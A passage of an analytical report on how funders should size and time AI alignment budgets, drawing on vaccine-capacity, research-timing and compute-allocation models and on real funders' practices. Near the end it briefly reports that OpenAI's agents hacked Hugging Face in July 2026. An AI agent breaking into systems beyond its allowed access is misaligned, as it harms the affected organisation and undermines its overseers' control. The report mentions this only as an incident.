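To measure severity, Glennerster and colleagues value each life at $1.3m, a worldwide average, and add lost output and lost schooling. They estimate that ten times as many deaths go with about three times the lost output, though this rests on only five epidemics. Expected losses average $712bn a year, much of it from the rarest and worst pandemics. The baseline assumes that no pandemic will be deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. Removing that cap raises the gain from building early to $1.26tn.

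Delay matters because the harm continues until people are vaccinated. In the model, vaccinating the 13% of people at highest risk removes about 40% of the harm that vaccines can prevent, and vaccinating 70% of everyone removes all of it. The next pandemic at least half as deadly as Covid carries an expected loss of $8.4tn in present value. Waiting to build averts $246bn of this and building early averts $785bn, a difference of $539bn. Subtracting the extra cost of $35bn leaves the $504bn. (The paper's text puts the extra cost at $27bn, but only the $35bn in its results table fits the other figures.)

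Building early therefore averts another 6.4% of the expected loss, about ten times the 0.6% that the sizing example assumes for alignment research. The vaccine programme is worthwhile at several sizes. Half the capacity costs $30bn and gains $303bn, and nearly twice the capacity costs $113bn and gains $705bn. Each further dollar gains less than the one before, as under the sizing rule.

A few years without a pandemic would do little to weaken the case for building vaccine capacity early, because the chance of a pandemic would have to fall 20-fold before waiting became the better choice. In the sizing example, if the chance of a reversal fell 20-fold, from 3% a year to 0.15%, the funder would keep only 8% of the budget. Much of the case for standby vaccine capacity therefore depends on how effective vaccines are, and an alignment funder can't rely on that argument.

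### Why a factory is easier to price than a research team

Glennerster and colleagues estimate that capacity costs $1.50 for each yearly course of mRNA vaccine and $3 for a course of any other kind, so capacity for 8 billion mRNA courses and 16 billion others costs $60bn. Adding a second identical factory doubles the number of doses, but a second research team may miss the same idea as the first. Over two decades, 70% of vaccine programmes failed in clinical trials, and nobody has a comparable failure rate for alignment methods.

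In the model, drug companies also rent the idle factory capacity to make routine vaccines, which recovers 70% of its cost. For an alignment team, the equivalent of rent is useful work on current AI models. If that work were worth 70 cents per dollar of budget, the sizing rule would keep 85% instead of 63%.

After Covid, owners began to give up vaccine production capacity they already had. At the peak, the world made 580 million doses of mRNA vaccine a month. Glennerster and colleagues cite reports from 2022 that owners were shutting down some of this capacity as demand fell, and warned a year later that owners were converting more of it to other uses.

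Europe has since paid to keep some capacity ready. HaDEA (2023), the European Union's health and digital agency, hired four contractors to keep capacity for 325 million doses a year in working order. That is less than three weeks of the world's peak mRNA output. The newer European Vaccines Hub is setting up a network of factories that can make vaccines quickly in a crisis, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2025), Germany's vaccine regulator. In 2026 the European Commission planned a pilot to reserve manufacturing capacity for protective equipment too.

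Paying for a reserve doesn't guarantee that it will work. During Covid the American manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions failed to fulfil its reserve contracts because of cross-contamination. Glennerster and colleagues therefore want contracts to encourage reserve factories to make other vaccines in years without a pandemic. An alignment reserve team likewise needs regular work finding faults in real models, because without it the funder has no evidence that the team could find them in an emergency.

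### Extra weight for early risks

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asks how to divide safety work between AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives in the following 50. The argument starts from not knowing how hard the problem is. If solving it could take anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it, then every doubling of the total adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years, for example, helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000.

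One more year of work is therefore worth less the more work people will do in total before the deadline. An early deadline leaves less time, so each year of work counts for more. The value of preparing for early AI, relative to late AI, is

(p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁),

where 1 stands for early AI and 2 for late AI. The chance of facing each is p, the relevance of today's work to it is n, and the total work it will receive is r. Researchers at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. Going by their medians, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and late AI would receive ten times as much work. The product is 3.3, so work for early AI was about three times as valuable despite being much less likely to be needed.

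This assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt also models the opposite extreme, in which the field grows exponentially and 1% more work today leads to 1% more work at every later date. Early deadlines then lose most of their advantage, and the ratio falls to 0.66, which favours work for late AI by about 50%. The truth probably lies between the two.

The researchers' estimates differ so much that either conclusion could reverse. In the first calculation, the lowest estimate of every input gives a ratio of 0.12 and the highest gives 153. The likelihoods are also out of date. If a funder today thought early and late AI equally likely and kept the other medians, the two ratios would be 15 and 3, both favouring early AI.

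The same reasoning applies to reversals. At 3% a year, the chance of a reversal is about 6% in the next two years and 13% in the five years after that. Suppose four times as much research would be complete by the later reversal as by the early one (an invented figure). Preparing for the early one is then worth about 1.8 times as much, although it is less than half as likely. The sizing rule lacks this weighting because it treats all years alike. A funder who accepts the weighting should phase in a cut over several years.

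Cotton-Barratt also points out that it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on this work when it will probably look like a waste. If an early danger has a 1% chance of arriving, then in most of the cases where it doesn't, people will look back and think the chance was practically zero. A funder keeping an alignment reserve would have the same difficulty recruiting people.

### Research as a stock that loses value

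Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single donor with a pot of money set aside for AI safety. Each year the donor spends x on research and y on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. M is the money left, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence. With the model's main guesses filled in, the yearly changes are

M′ = rM − x − y

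R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The return on savings, r, starts at 20% and settles at 8.5%. The factor c shrinks over time because more groups compete to influence AI developers. Spending is raised to the powers of 0.3 and 0.2, so returns diminish quickly. For example, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

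S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that things go well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the midpoint, where the chance is 50%, and l sets the steepness. The donor chooses a spending schedule that maximizes the average of Q over possible AGI arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year.

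The 0.03 and 0.25 are guesses about yearly depreciation. Research loses 3% of its value as it becomes irrelevant or people forget it, and influence loses 25% as companies rise and fall. The research figure looks low. Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. They spread this loss over 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is only 28 years, which implies a loss of 4% to 16% a year. A rate of 3% could still suit a field that also does much work unrelated to current models.

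The table shows how much would be left after a complete stop.

| Asset | Yearly loss | Left after two years | Left after seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, original guess | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| Vaccine factories | 8% | 85% | 56% |
| Research, fastest corrected rate | 16% | 73% | 33% |
| Influence | 25% | 61% | 17% |

A funder who closed a programme for two years would keep most of the value of its papers but lose about two-fifths of its influence. The 0.6% in the sizing example depends partly on developers adopting a remedy in time, so a small reserve should include some people the developers' engineers already know and trust.

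### Why easier alignment can mean faster spending

Cook and Corlouer give the best average spending for 2022–2030 as a share of the donor's funds. Where their text gives more than one figure, the table lists them all.

| Difficulty | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% or 6% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

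The dates are medians. If AGI is likely by 2030, harder alignment calls for faster spending. With later dates the order reverses, and the donor spends fastest when alignment is easy. The inconsistent figures don't affect the reversal, because even the highest "hard" figure in each column is below the "medium" one.

The S-shaped curve explains the reversal. Its slope at any point, l × Q × (1 − Q), is the value of one more unit of preparedness.

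| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI arrived at once | Steepness, l | Gain from one more unit | Units needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 3.8 points | 5.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 0.9 points | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 points | 64 |

In the easy case, the donor is already close to the steep part of the curve, so spending now pays off quickly. In the hard case, the steep part is far away and each unit of preparedness adds only about a twentieth as much. A donor with 20 or 30 years can invest the money and spend more later. A donor who expects AGI by 2030 doesn't have that time, so the best plan in the hard case is to spend quickly and get as far up the curve as possible.

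"Easy" in this model means only a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. Further up the easy curve, the gain from more work shrinks again. A funder who already had a 99% chance of success would gain 0.2 percentage points from another unit of preparedness, as little as in the hard case. The result therefore doesn't imply that a funder should spend faster as today's models look better.

A funder may also believe that AGI will probably go well whatever anyone does. Cook and Corlouer tell users to describe only the worlds in which the work makes a difference. Including the other worlds would change the overall chance of success but not the best spending schedule, because the donor's money in the model can only go to AI safety, now or later. The model can therefore help a funder decide how fast to spend the pot, but not whether the pot should be smaller.

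One of its sensitivity tests comes closer to answering that question. Halving the donor's starting money lowers the expected chance of success, after discounting, from 0.317 to 0.219. Multiplying the money by ten raises it only to 0.668. On these guesses, the loss from halving the money is serious and much larger than the gain from adding the same amount.

### A late warning, and the age of the inputs

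Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a moment when the donor learns for certain that AGI is close. The measure of success rises by 36% if the donor can spend 10% of its money in the last six months, and by 56% if it has a year's warning and can spend 20%. A starting chance of 30% would become about 41% in the first case and 47% in the second.

Even so, the possibility of a warning raises the best rate of spending beforehand, so the model doesn't favour saving the money for the alarm. One likely reason is the assumption that last-minute money buys very little research by itself. Doubling it adds less than 4% to the output, while doubling the existing research makes the last-minute work 23% more productive. This is another reason to fund researchers rather than hold cash.

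The 36% and 56% figures have a technical flaw. Research output depends on spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Measuring money in thousands of dollars instead of millions therefore multiplies output before the alarm by about eight, but output after it by only 1.4. This makes the gain from an alarm depend on the unit of money, though it shouldn't. The main spending rates assume no alarm, so they don't have this problem.

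They are dated, though. The starting pot of $4bn is about an eighth of the wealth then committed to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the first version appeared. The main AI safety funders now expect to give about $1.85bn in 2026, more than the model's highest spending rate, 35%, would have taken from a $4bn pot. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040. Half of the decade that the spending rates cover has passed.

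Cook and Corlouer say their inputs are guesses, some made with no more than five minutes' thought. A later simulation drew nearly all of the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best constant spending rate was then only 4–6% of the pot a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The claimed benefits also need checking, because for medium difficulty and AGI by 2040, the results table gives a 15% improvement over spending 4% a year, while the discussion gives about 30%.

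### Dividing a company's computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models one AI company over the 18 months in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. At first the company devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. A regulator can shift more computing power to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received in that period.

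Safety research builds up knowledge, and each unit of knowledge cuts every later danger by the same proportion. At the starting allocation, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore makes knowledge grow only 36% faster. The largest constant share customers can pay for is 14.8%. The next table compares that share with the best schedule that varies over time and leaves capability research unchanged.

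| Chance of catastrophe with no change | Safety share of 14.8% throughout | More safety research early on |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 51% |
| 25% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

The better schedule starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and falls back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects against everything that comes after it, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. This agrees with the extra weight that Cotton-Barratt gives to early work, but it depends on the knowledge staying useful. In a variant where half of what researchers learn at the start is no longer useful by the end, the chance of catastrophe with no change in the allocation is 87% instead of 75%.

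The 75% and the productivity of safety research come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the table shows what follows from that group's judgements. The same schedule is best in every row because the regulator has already decided how much customers may lose and only chooses how best to use that loss. But the schedule removes 24 percentage points of risk in the top row and only 2.4 in the bottom one. A regulator who thought the danger was only 5% and had to show that the benefit justified the loss to customers might ask them to give up less.

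Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56bn on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, moving another 9.8% into safety, as the 14.8% rule would, comes to about $2.2bn a year, more than all the main AI safety funders combined expect to give in 2026. A funder whose grantees mostly need computing power should therefore watch how companies use theirs and, if that changes, recalculate what work would continue without its funding.

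### Committing before anyone knows how well the research works

Gan also supposes that the regulator must fix the shares before learning how safety research works. The model's 13 versions vary in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues afterwards. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the fixed shares come within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant shares chosen with full knowledge. When safety work does advance capability, the shortfall can reach 5.9 points under the main budget, because a regulator who had known this could have afforded more safety research.

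Despite this finding, a funder may still have reason to find out whether alignment research works. If the research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the fixed shares are still the best use of the regulator's budget, but the chance of catastrophe is about 97%. The regulator has no regrets only because it can't do anything else with the budget.

An alignment funder also chooses how much to spend, and that choice depends heavily on how productive the research is. If research averted a quarter as much harm as the sizing example assumes, the best share to keep would fall from 63% to 30%.

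### What drives the differences

| Model | What it chooses | Main result | If alignment looks easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues | Vaccine capacity to build in advance | Net gain of $504bn | Equivalent fall in risk must be 20-fold before the programme loses |
| Cotton-Barratt | Work for early or late AI | Early work worth 3.3 or 0.66 times as much | No change if both become safer equally |
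| Cook and Corlouer | How fast to spend a fixed pot | 5% to 35% a year | Faster spending if AGI is far off, slower if it is near |
| Gan | How to divide computing power | Catastrophe risk falls from 75% to 51% | Same division, smaller benefit |
| Sizing rule | Share of a budget to keep | 63% | Smaller share, such as 37% at a 1% yearly chance of reversal |

The most important assumption is whether the money has any other use. The donor in Cook and Corlouer has no other use for it, and the regulator in Gan has a fixed sacrifice to allocate, so good news about alignment can't lead either of them to spend on something else. The vaccine model and the sizing rule weigh the cost against the benefit, as Jones's model does for a whole economy. Citing a recommended rate of 5% to 35% a year doesn't settle whether to make a cut, because that rate assumes the money has no other use.

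The models also differ on what research achieves before an emergency. In Cook and Corlouer and in Gan, research accumulates, so a year without funding leaves a gap that remains unless somebody fills it. The sizing rule counts only the time needed to rebuild, so in this respect it probably allows cuts that are too deep.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, lower the best share to keep funded. Counting a half-rebuilt field as half as valuable as a full one already lowers it to about 40%. If output is proportional to funding to the power of 0.3, as Cook and Corlouer guess, the share falls to about 27%, or $133m, which would still produce about two-thirds of the original output. Their plausible range for that power, 0.1 to 0.6, gives shares from 16% to 34%. Applying their guess here is a stretch, because it describes a large donor's spending over a year, not an emergency. Still, the figures show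 that a small core could be worth far more than its share of the budget.

The S-shaped curve weakens that argument for the hardest problems. If a reversal showed that the field was far down the flat part of the curve, two-thirds of the usual output might achieve almost nothing, and the original 63% would be more accurate.

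## How funders have set their alignment budgets

We found no published alignment budget that combines a reversal probability, a rebuild lag and a damage figure. Funders may make this calculation privately, but they publicly explain their spending by the good grants they can find, the staff they have to find them, the share of a larger budget they think safety deserves, or the futures they want to prepare for. A funder using the sizing rule still needs to understand these reasons, because they affect how the rest of the field would respond to good news or a reversal.

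### Good grants, and staff to find them

In a 2025 request for proposals on technical safety, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40m over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good. Its technical safety grants that year totaled $157m, up from $46m in 2024. In its annual letter, chief executive Alexander Berger explains that better models had made experiments more practical, so the main shortages were now money and talent instead of useful research ideas.

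Berger describes the organisation's traditional method as equalising marginal returns. An extra dollar should do about as much good in one fund as in any other, and if it doesn't, money should move to the fund where it would do more good. Under this method, good news about alignment would shrink the alignment budget gradually, as fewer alignment grants did as much good as the money could do elsewhere.

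He now wants staff to think less about the marginal dollar. Many of the best grants turned out to be far above the bar, but they existed only because someone at Coefficient Giving had recruited a founder. Others looked unpromising at the start. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. That project became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

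Founding organisations takes a lot of staff time, and few people do this work. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. If they gave away the $1.85bn that the main funders expect to spend in 2026, each would handle between $31m and $62m on average. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also reports a shortage of grantmakers. When Coefficient Giving was recruiting in May 2026, it argued that having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. It had closed one of its requests for proposals so that staff could look for founders instead, and in September it opened *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to start ambitious safety projects.

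One critic, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the shortage hard to believe. That fund hires temporary grantmakers for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The critic argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the other fund should stop if it does harm. A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that some groups with funding gaps want a wider mix of donors, some are waiting for a review, and some would use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for funding. These reasons explain why gaps persist, but they don't show that Coefficient Giving's slower method picks better grants, and neither side compared the results of the two methods.

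The shortage is a reason for a funder planning a cut to keep grantmakers, as well as researchers, in its standing capacity. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* argues that additional grantmakers open up new research areas as well as improving choices at the margin. After a reversal, somebody would have to open up new areas quickly. If the funder in the sizing example keeps 63% of the field, each month of delay before rebuilding starts adds about $18m to its expected yearly loss. Ten grantmakers at an invented $300,000 each would cost $3m a year, so they would be worth keeping if they shortened the delay by as little as five days.

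Coefficient Giving explains its expansion by arguing that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money arriving in two years. This is close to the idea of a rebuild lag, but Coefficient Giving is preparing for powerful AI to arrive soon and for a wave of new donations, and wants organisations that can use both. It doesn't discuss what to do if alignment starts to look easy.

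### A grant in two parts

Coefficient Giving's $160m grant to Resolution has at least the outward form of an option. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108m, including a small budget for grants to other groups, and another $52m that depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. Berger called the grant Coefficient Giving's biggest in technical AI safety so far, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) puts it at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when that was a new nonprofit. Resolution was about a month old, and the two organisations went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

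Splitting a grant in this way protects the funder if the grantee can't expand. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Resolution hires well, in which case another $52m of spending would produce $100m of benefits, and that otherwise it would produce only $20m. (The probability and the benefits are invented.) Promising the $52m unconditionally is worth

60% × $100m + 40% × $20m − $52m = $16m.

Paying the money only if hiring goes well is worth 60% × $48m, or $28.8m. This is $12.8m more than paying it unconditionally, because the funder avoids giving money to an understaffed organisation that would use it badly.

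But Resolution's hiring and compute needs don't show whether alignment is hard. If a decisive test next year showed that alignment was easy, Resolution would still meet the published conditions as long as it had hired well and needed the computing power. The grant also wouldn't grow beyond $160m if the test showed that alignment was hard. The owner of a real option can also decide whether to exercise it, but neither organisation has said publicly whether Coefficient Giving could refuse to pay after Resolution met the conditions. If it couldn't, the grant is closer to a conditional promise than to a real option.

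The base payment does more for preparedness because it pays for a team however reassuring the next few models look. If Resolution doesn't make progress towards solving alignment, it hopes to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard, so part of the grant pays for information. A funder who wanted an option in case the evidence reversed could add a third part. It might agree in advance to release more money within a month if an outside panel judged that a standard training method had failed, and to let the grant end on schedule if the panel found strong evidence that the method worked.

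Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution wants to have a mix of funders after it has shown that AI systems can speed up its theoretical and experimental work. Until then, it could close if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

### Marginal-value curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders to draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much they would value the next dollar at each level of funding. Software then simulates how the recommenders would spend the money, giving each portion to the applicant for whom they value it most. The recommenders discuss the result, revise their curves and run the simulation again, and the donors make the final decisions. The fund calls this the S-process (S for simulation).

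Suppose a recommender is dividing $10m between an alignment group and a biosecurity group. The first dollar to the alignment group is worth 10 points, and the value of the next dollar falls by one point for every $1m the group receives. The first dollar to the biosecurity group is worth 6 points, and the value of the next dollar falls by half a point per $1m. The alignment group gets $6m and the biosecurity group $4m, because at those amounts the next dollar to either group is worth 4 points.

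Now suppose good news about alignment halves the recommender's whole curve for the first group. The split becomes $4m and $6m. The alignment group loses a third of its money although every dollar it receives is worth half as much as before, because the early dollars are still valuable. A yes-or-no decision on each applicant could have cut it off completely. (The points are invented.)

The method suits insurance reasoning because the sizing rule is a marginal-value curve. For the funder with $500m, another dollar of standing capacity averts about $5.20 of expected loss when it keeps a quarter of the field, $1.70 when it keeps half, and exactly $1 at 63%. A recommender could compare these returns with those of other grants. If the best alternative produced $1.50 of benefits per dollar, the funder should stop at 54%, or $268m, and spend the rest on the alternative.

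However, the curves divide a sum that donors have already chosen, so they don't determine how large it should be. They could if donors added a curve for the value of keeping the money. The method also doesn't require recommenders to consider reversals. One who bases a curve on the papers expected this year will undervalue a team that would be useful mainly in an emergency. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen discusses Oliver Habryka's plans for a better platform to run the process.

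### Fixed shares

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

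Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the company's 2023 compute. Suppose a company held 100 units of compute in the year it made such a pledge and doubled its holdings every year. If it spread the promised 20 units evenly over four years, the team would get five units a year, which is 5% of the company's compute in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

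A share of current compute would avoid this. The more important difference between OpenAI's pledge and the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a minimum share is that governments could impose the minimum on every company. A company that keeps a private pledge gives up compute while its rivals don't, so it has a reason to break the pledge just when the race is close. A rule that binds every company removes much of that reason, though inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research. A company short of compute would be tempted to count work that mainly makes its chatbots more useful.

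Fixed shares have some merit when nobody knows how productive the research is. In most versions of Gan's model, shares chosen without that knowledge did nearly as well as the best constant ones. But a fixed share doesn't adjust to good news or to a reversal. Funding rises and falls with the company, so it might pay for far more research than the risk justifies in a boom and then shrink when the company loses customers after a disaster.

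### Preparing for several scenarios

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough to align advanced AI, and misuse and social disruption are the larger worries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably align advanced AI, and Anthropic would try to prove this and persuade the world's institutions to halt its development. The company spreads its research across methods that would help in different scenarios and tries to learn which scenario is real.

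Of these organisations, Anthropic comes closest to planning for a reversal. It warned that signs of the pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that it should act as though it could still be in that scenario until it had enough evidence otherwise. A company that followed this literally would not close its alignment programme after a few well-behaved models. But the document doesn't assign probabilities or budget shares to its three scenarios. A portfolio could put 1% or 40% of spending towards the worst one, so an outsider can't tell whether the company has prepared enough for it.

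The mix can also change with little notice. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in "Interpretability team priorities update" that the team would shift from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well enough for the company to use such tools in monitors. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

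That looks sensible for a company that expects dangerous systems soon. In the sizing example, an 18-month project started on the day of a reversal would finish within the warning period only about 35% of the time, so research that produces usable tools beforehand has a clear advantage. The drawback is that fewer people at Anthropic will pursue the complete explanation, which would be most useful if the quick tools failed and the warning period turned out to be long. A funder that had assumed Anthropic would pay for that work should lower its estimate of counterfactual capacity and ask whether a university or nonprofit could take on some of it.

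One individual grantmaker goes further than Anthropic in stating probabilities. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* treats catastrophe from unaligned superintelligence as nearly certain if alignment theory stays near its current level, and puts the existential risk from a set of other AI problems in the low tens of percent. The grantmaker therefore funds only work that might delay or avert a catastrophe from unaligned superintelligence, especially technical research ambitious enough to apply to very powerful systems. The grantmaker uses these probabilities to decide what kind of work to fund, not how much. The strategy doesn't need a reversal probability because it already assumes that alignment is hard.

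### Government programmes

The UK AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15m from the government and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. The project funds research and offers computing power. At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time.

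Urgency and neglect are good reasons to fund work on a visible problem, but they would weaken if alignment began to look easy. An insurance argument would weaken less, and officials use it elsewhere, as when the European Union pays factories to keep vaccine capacity it hopes not to need. The Alignment Project did not present itself as insurance, and it funds research projects but pays researchers no retainer to be available in an emergency. A government that wanted a reserve could add one cheaply by paying past grantees to keep their tools working and join a yearly exercise.

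A finance ministry's income depends on the whole economy, so public funding would also suffer less than a technology investor's budget if AI shares collapsed. The British programme has only part of this advantage, because its partners include an AI company whose contribution might disappear in such a collapse.

The table shows what each rule would do if nobody overrode it.

| Rule | Example | If alignment looks easier | After a reversal |
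|---|---|---|---|
| Fund what clears the bar, as fast as staff can find it | Coefficient Giving | Falls as fewer grants clear the bar | Grows until grantmakers run out of time |
| Pay in parts as the grantee grows | Resolution grant | No change if hiring goes well | No automatic increase |
| Compare marginal-value curves | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Money moves gradually to other applicants | Money moves back, within the donors' total |
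| Set a fixed share of compute | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | No change | No change |
| Spread work over scenarios | Anthropic | Shifts towards misuse and social effects | Shifts towards proving the danger |
| Fund an urgent, neglected problem | Alignment Project | Case for funding weakens | Waits for the next budget decision |

### Safety money and the price of AI companies

Much of the money behind these rules comes from investments in AI, including the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) shows that Coefficient Giving also has AI investments. It has committed future equity from those holdings to malaria nets, so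 a rise in their value would not all go to alignment.

Far more money may be coming. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Semafor's September write-up of an interview with Berger, includes a projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy. The figure depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5tn, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75bn at that price, to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

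Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies, such as Redwood Research's part in the Hugging Face investigation, increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A less direct danger is that a donor whose fortune would halve on the news that alignment is hard has a reason to hope otherwise, and may find ambiguous evidence more reassuring than someone with no shares would. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood is some evidence against this, since Redwood exposed failures at a leading company. But the temptation would be stronger when deciding whether to close a programme, because nobody outside would notice the missing findings.

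Berger writes in his letter that continued fast progress increasingly looks like the default to him, but he acknowledges in a footnote that this kind of reasoning can drive bubbles.

### Whether money would be scarce when a reversal came

A commenter on Chen's question about an 80% fall in the value of the leading AI companies suggested that the fall might not matter much to safety funders, because safety funding would be much less valuable in that world. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, dangerous systems would be further away, giving the field more time.

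The sizing rule supports part of this, since doubling the average warning time lowers the best budget from $317m to $252m. But a funder that lost 80% of its wealth and cut its original $500m budget in proportion would have only $100m left. With the other inputs unchanged, $100m would be the best budget only if the average warning time were about 19 years. So a slowdown reduces the money needed, but an 80% crash would probably reduce the money available by more, unless it also made a reversal much less likely.

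Other kinds of crash don't offer that reassurance. Chen mentions that the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another company's model. Shareholders would then lose heavily while the technology kept advancing. The reversal could also cause the crash, which is why AI shares looked like a poor reserve in the keep-or-close example.

Suppose a funder holds $1bn of AI shares as its emergency reserve. It sees a 10% chance of an 80% crash within two years and, at 3% a year, a 6% chance of a reversal in the same period. If the two were unrelated, the reserve would be worth $920m on average when a reversal came. If a reversal made a crash five times as likely, the average would be $600m, and half the time the funder would have only $200m. Nothing about the 10% has changed. A funder that looked only at the overall chance of a crash would miss the part of the risk that matters to it. (Apart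 from the 80% fall, these figures are invented or come from the sizing example.)

Recent events suggest that bad news about alignment does not always hurt AI shares. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352m to AI safety work in August, and Anthropic went public at a record valuation in November. The evidence is weak because the hack probably fell short of a reversal and involved a different company. Tan's race model gives another reason prices might hold up, since companies may keep deploying whatever the danger, and investors may reward them for it.

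AI shares protect a safety funder if AI advances faster than people expect, because the shares should rise just as there is more to do and less time to do it. This is a reasonable argument for Tallinn's policy. But the shares may not protect against surprises about alignment, so a funder could hold them as a hedge against fast progress and keep its reversal reserve in lower-risk assets.

It could also spend some of the money early, by paying a two-year grant in advance instead of in yearly instalments. It would then sell the shares that fund the researchers' salaries before a crash could lower their value. The funder would have less freedom to stop, but the researchers would still be there if the reversal and the crash came in the same month.

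Access to charitable money may be a bigger problem than the total amount. After an 80% fall, Anthropic's pledged shares would still be worth $15bn, about eight times what the main safety funders expect to give in 2026. But that money is for charity in general, and shareholders may have promised it elsewhere or be reluctant to sell after such a fall. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's business, recalled in Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), showed how quickly a major donor can disappear.

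### For and against calculating the budget

Coefficient Giving already relies on formal calculation in global health. In November 2026 it added $3.5bn to its commitments to the recommendations of GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar, bringing the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5bn (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). GiveWell has had nearly two decades to improve its analysis, and researchers can count how many children die with and without malaria nets, but alignment has no comparable history of analysis or measure of outcomes.

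The lack of data is the best argument against a formal budget. The 0.6% in the sizing example is the product of three guesses. The share of the field that the funder should keep falls to 18% if all three are halved and rises to 93% if all three are doubled. A programme officer could defend nearly any budget by adjusting the guesses within that range, and a result given to the nearest million dollars might make a board think the estimate is more certain than it is.

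A calculation would also have helped little with some of the best grants. In 2019, nobody could have sensibly estimated the value of a summer programme that some students wanted to start. Requiring an estimate might have discouraged the grant, and staff might have better spent the time looking for another founder.

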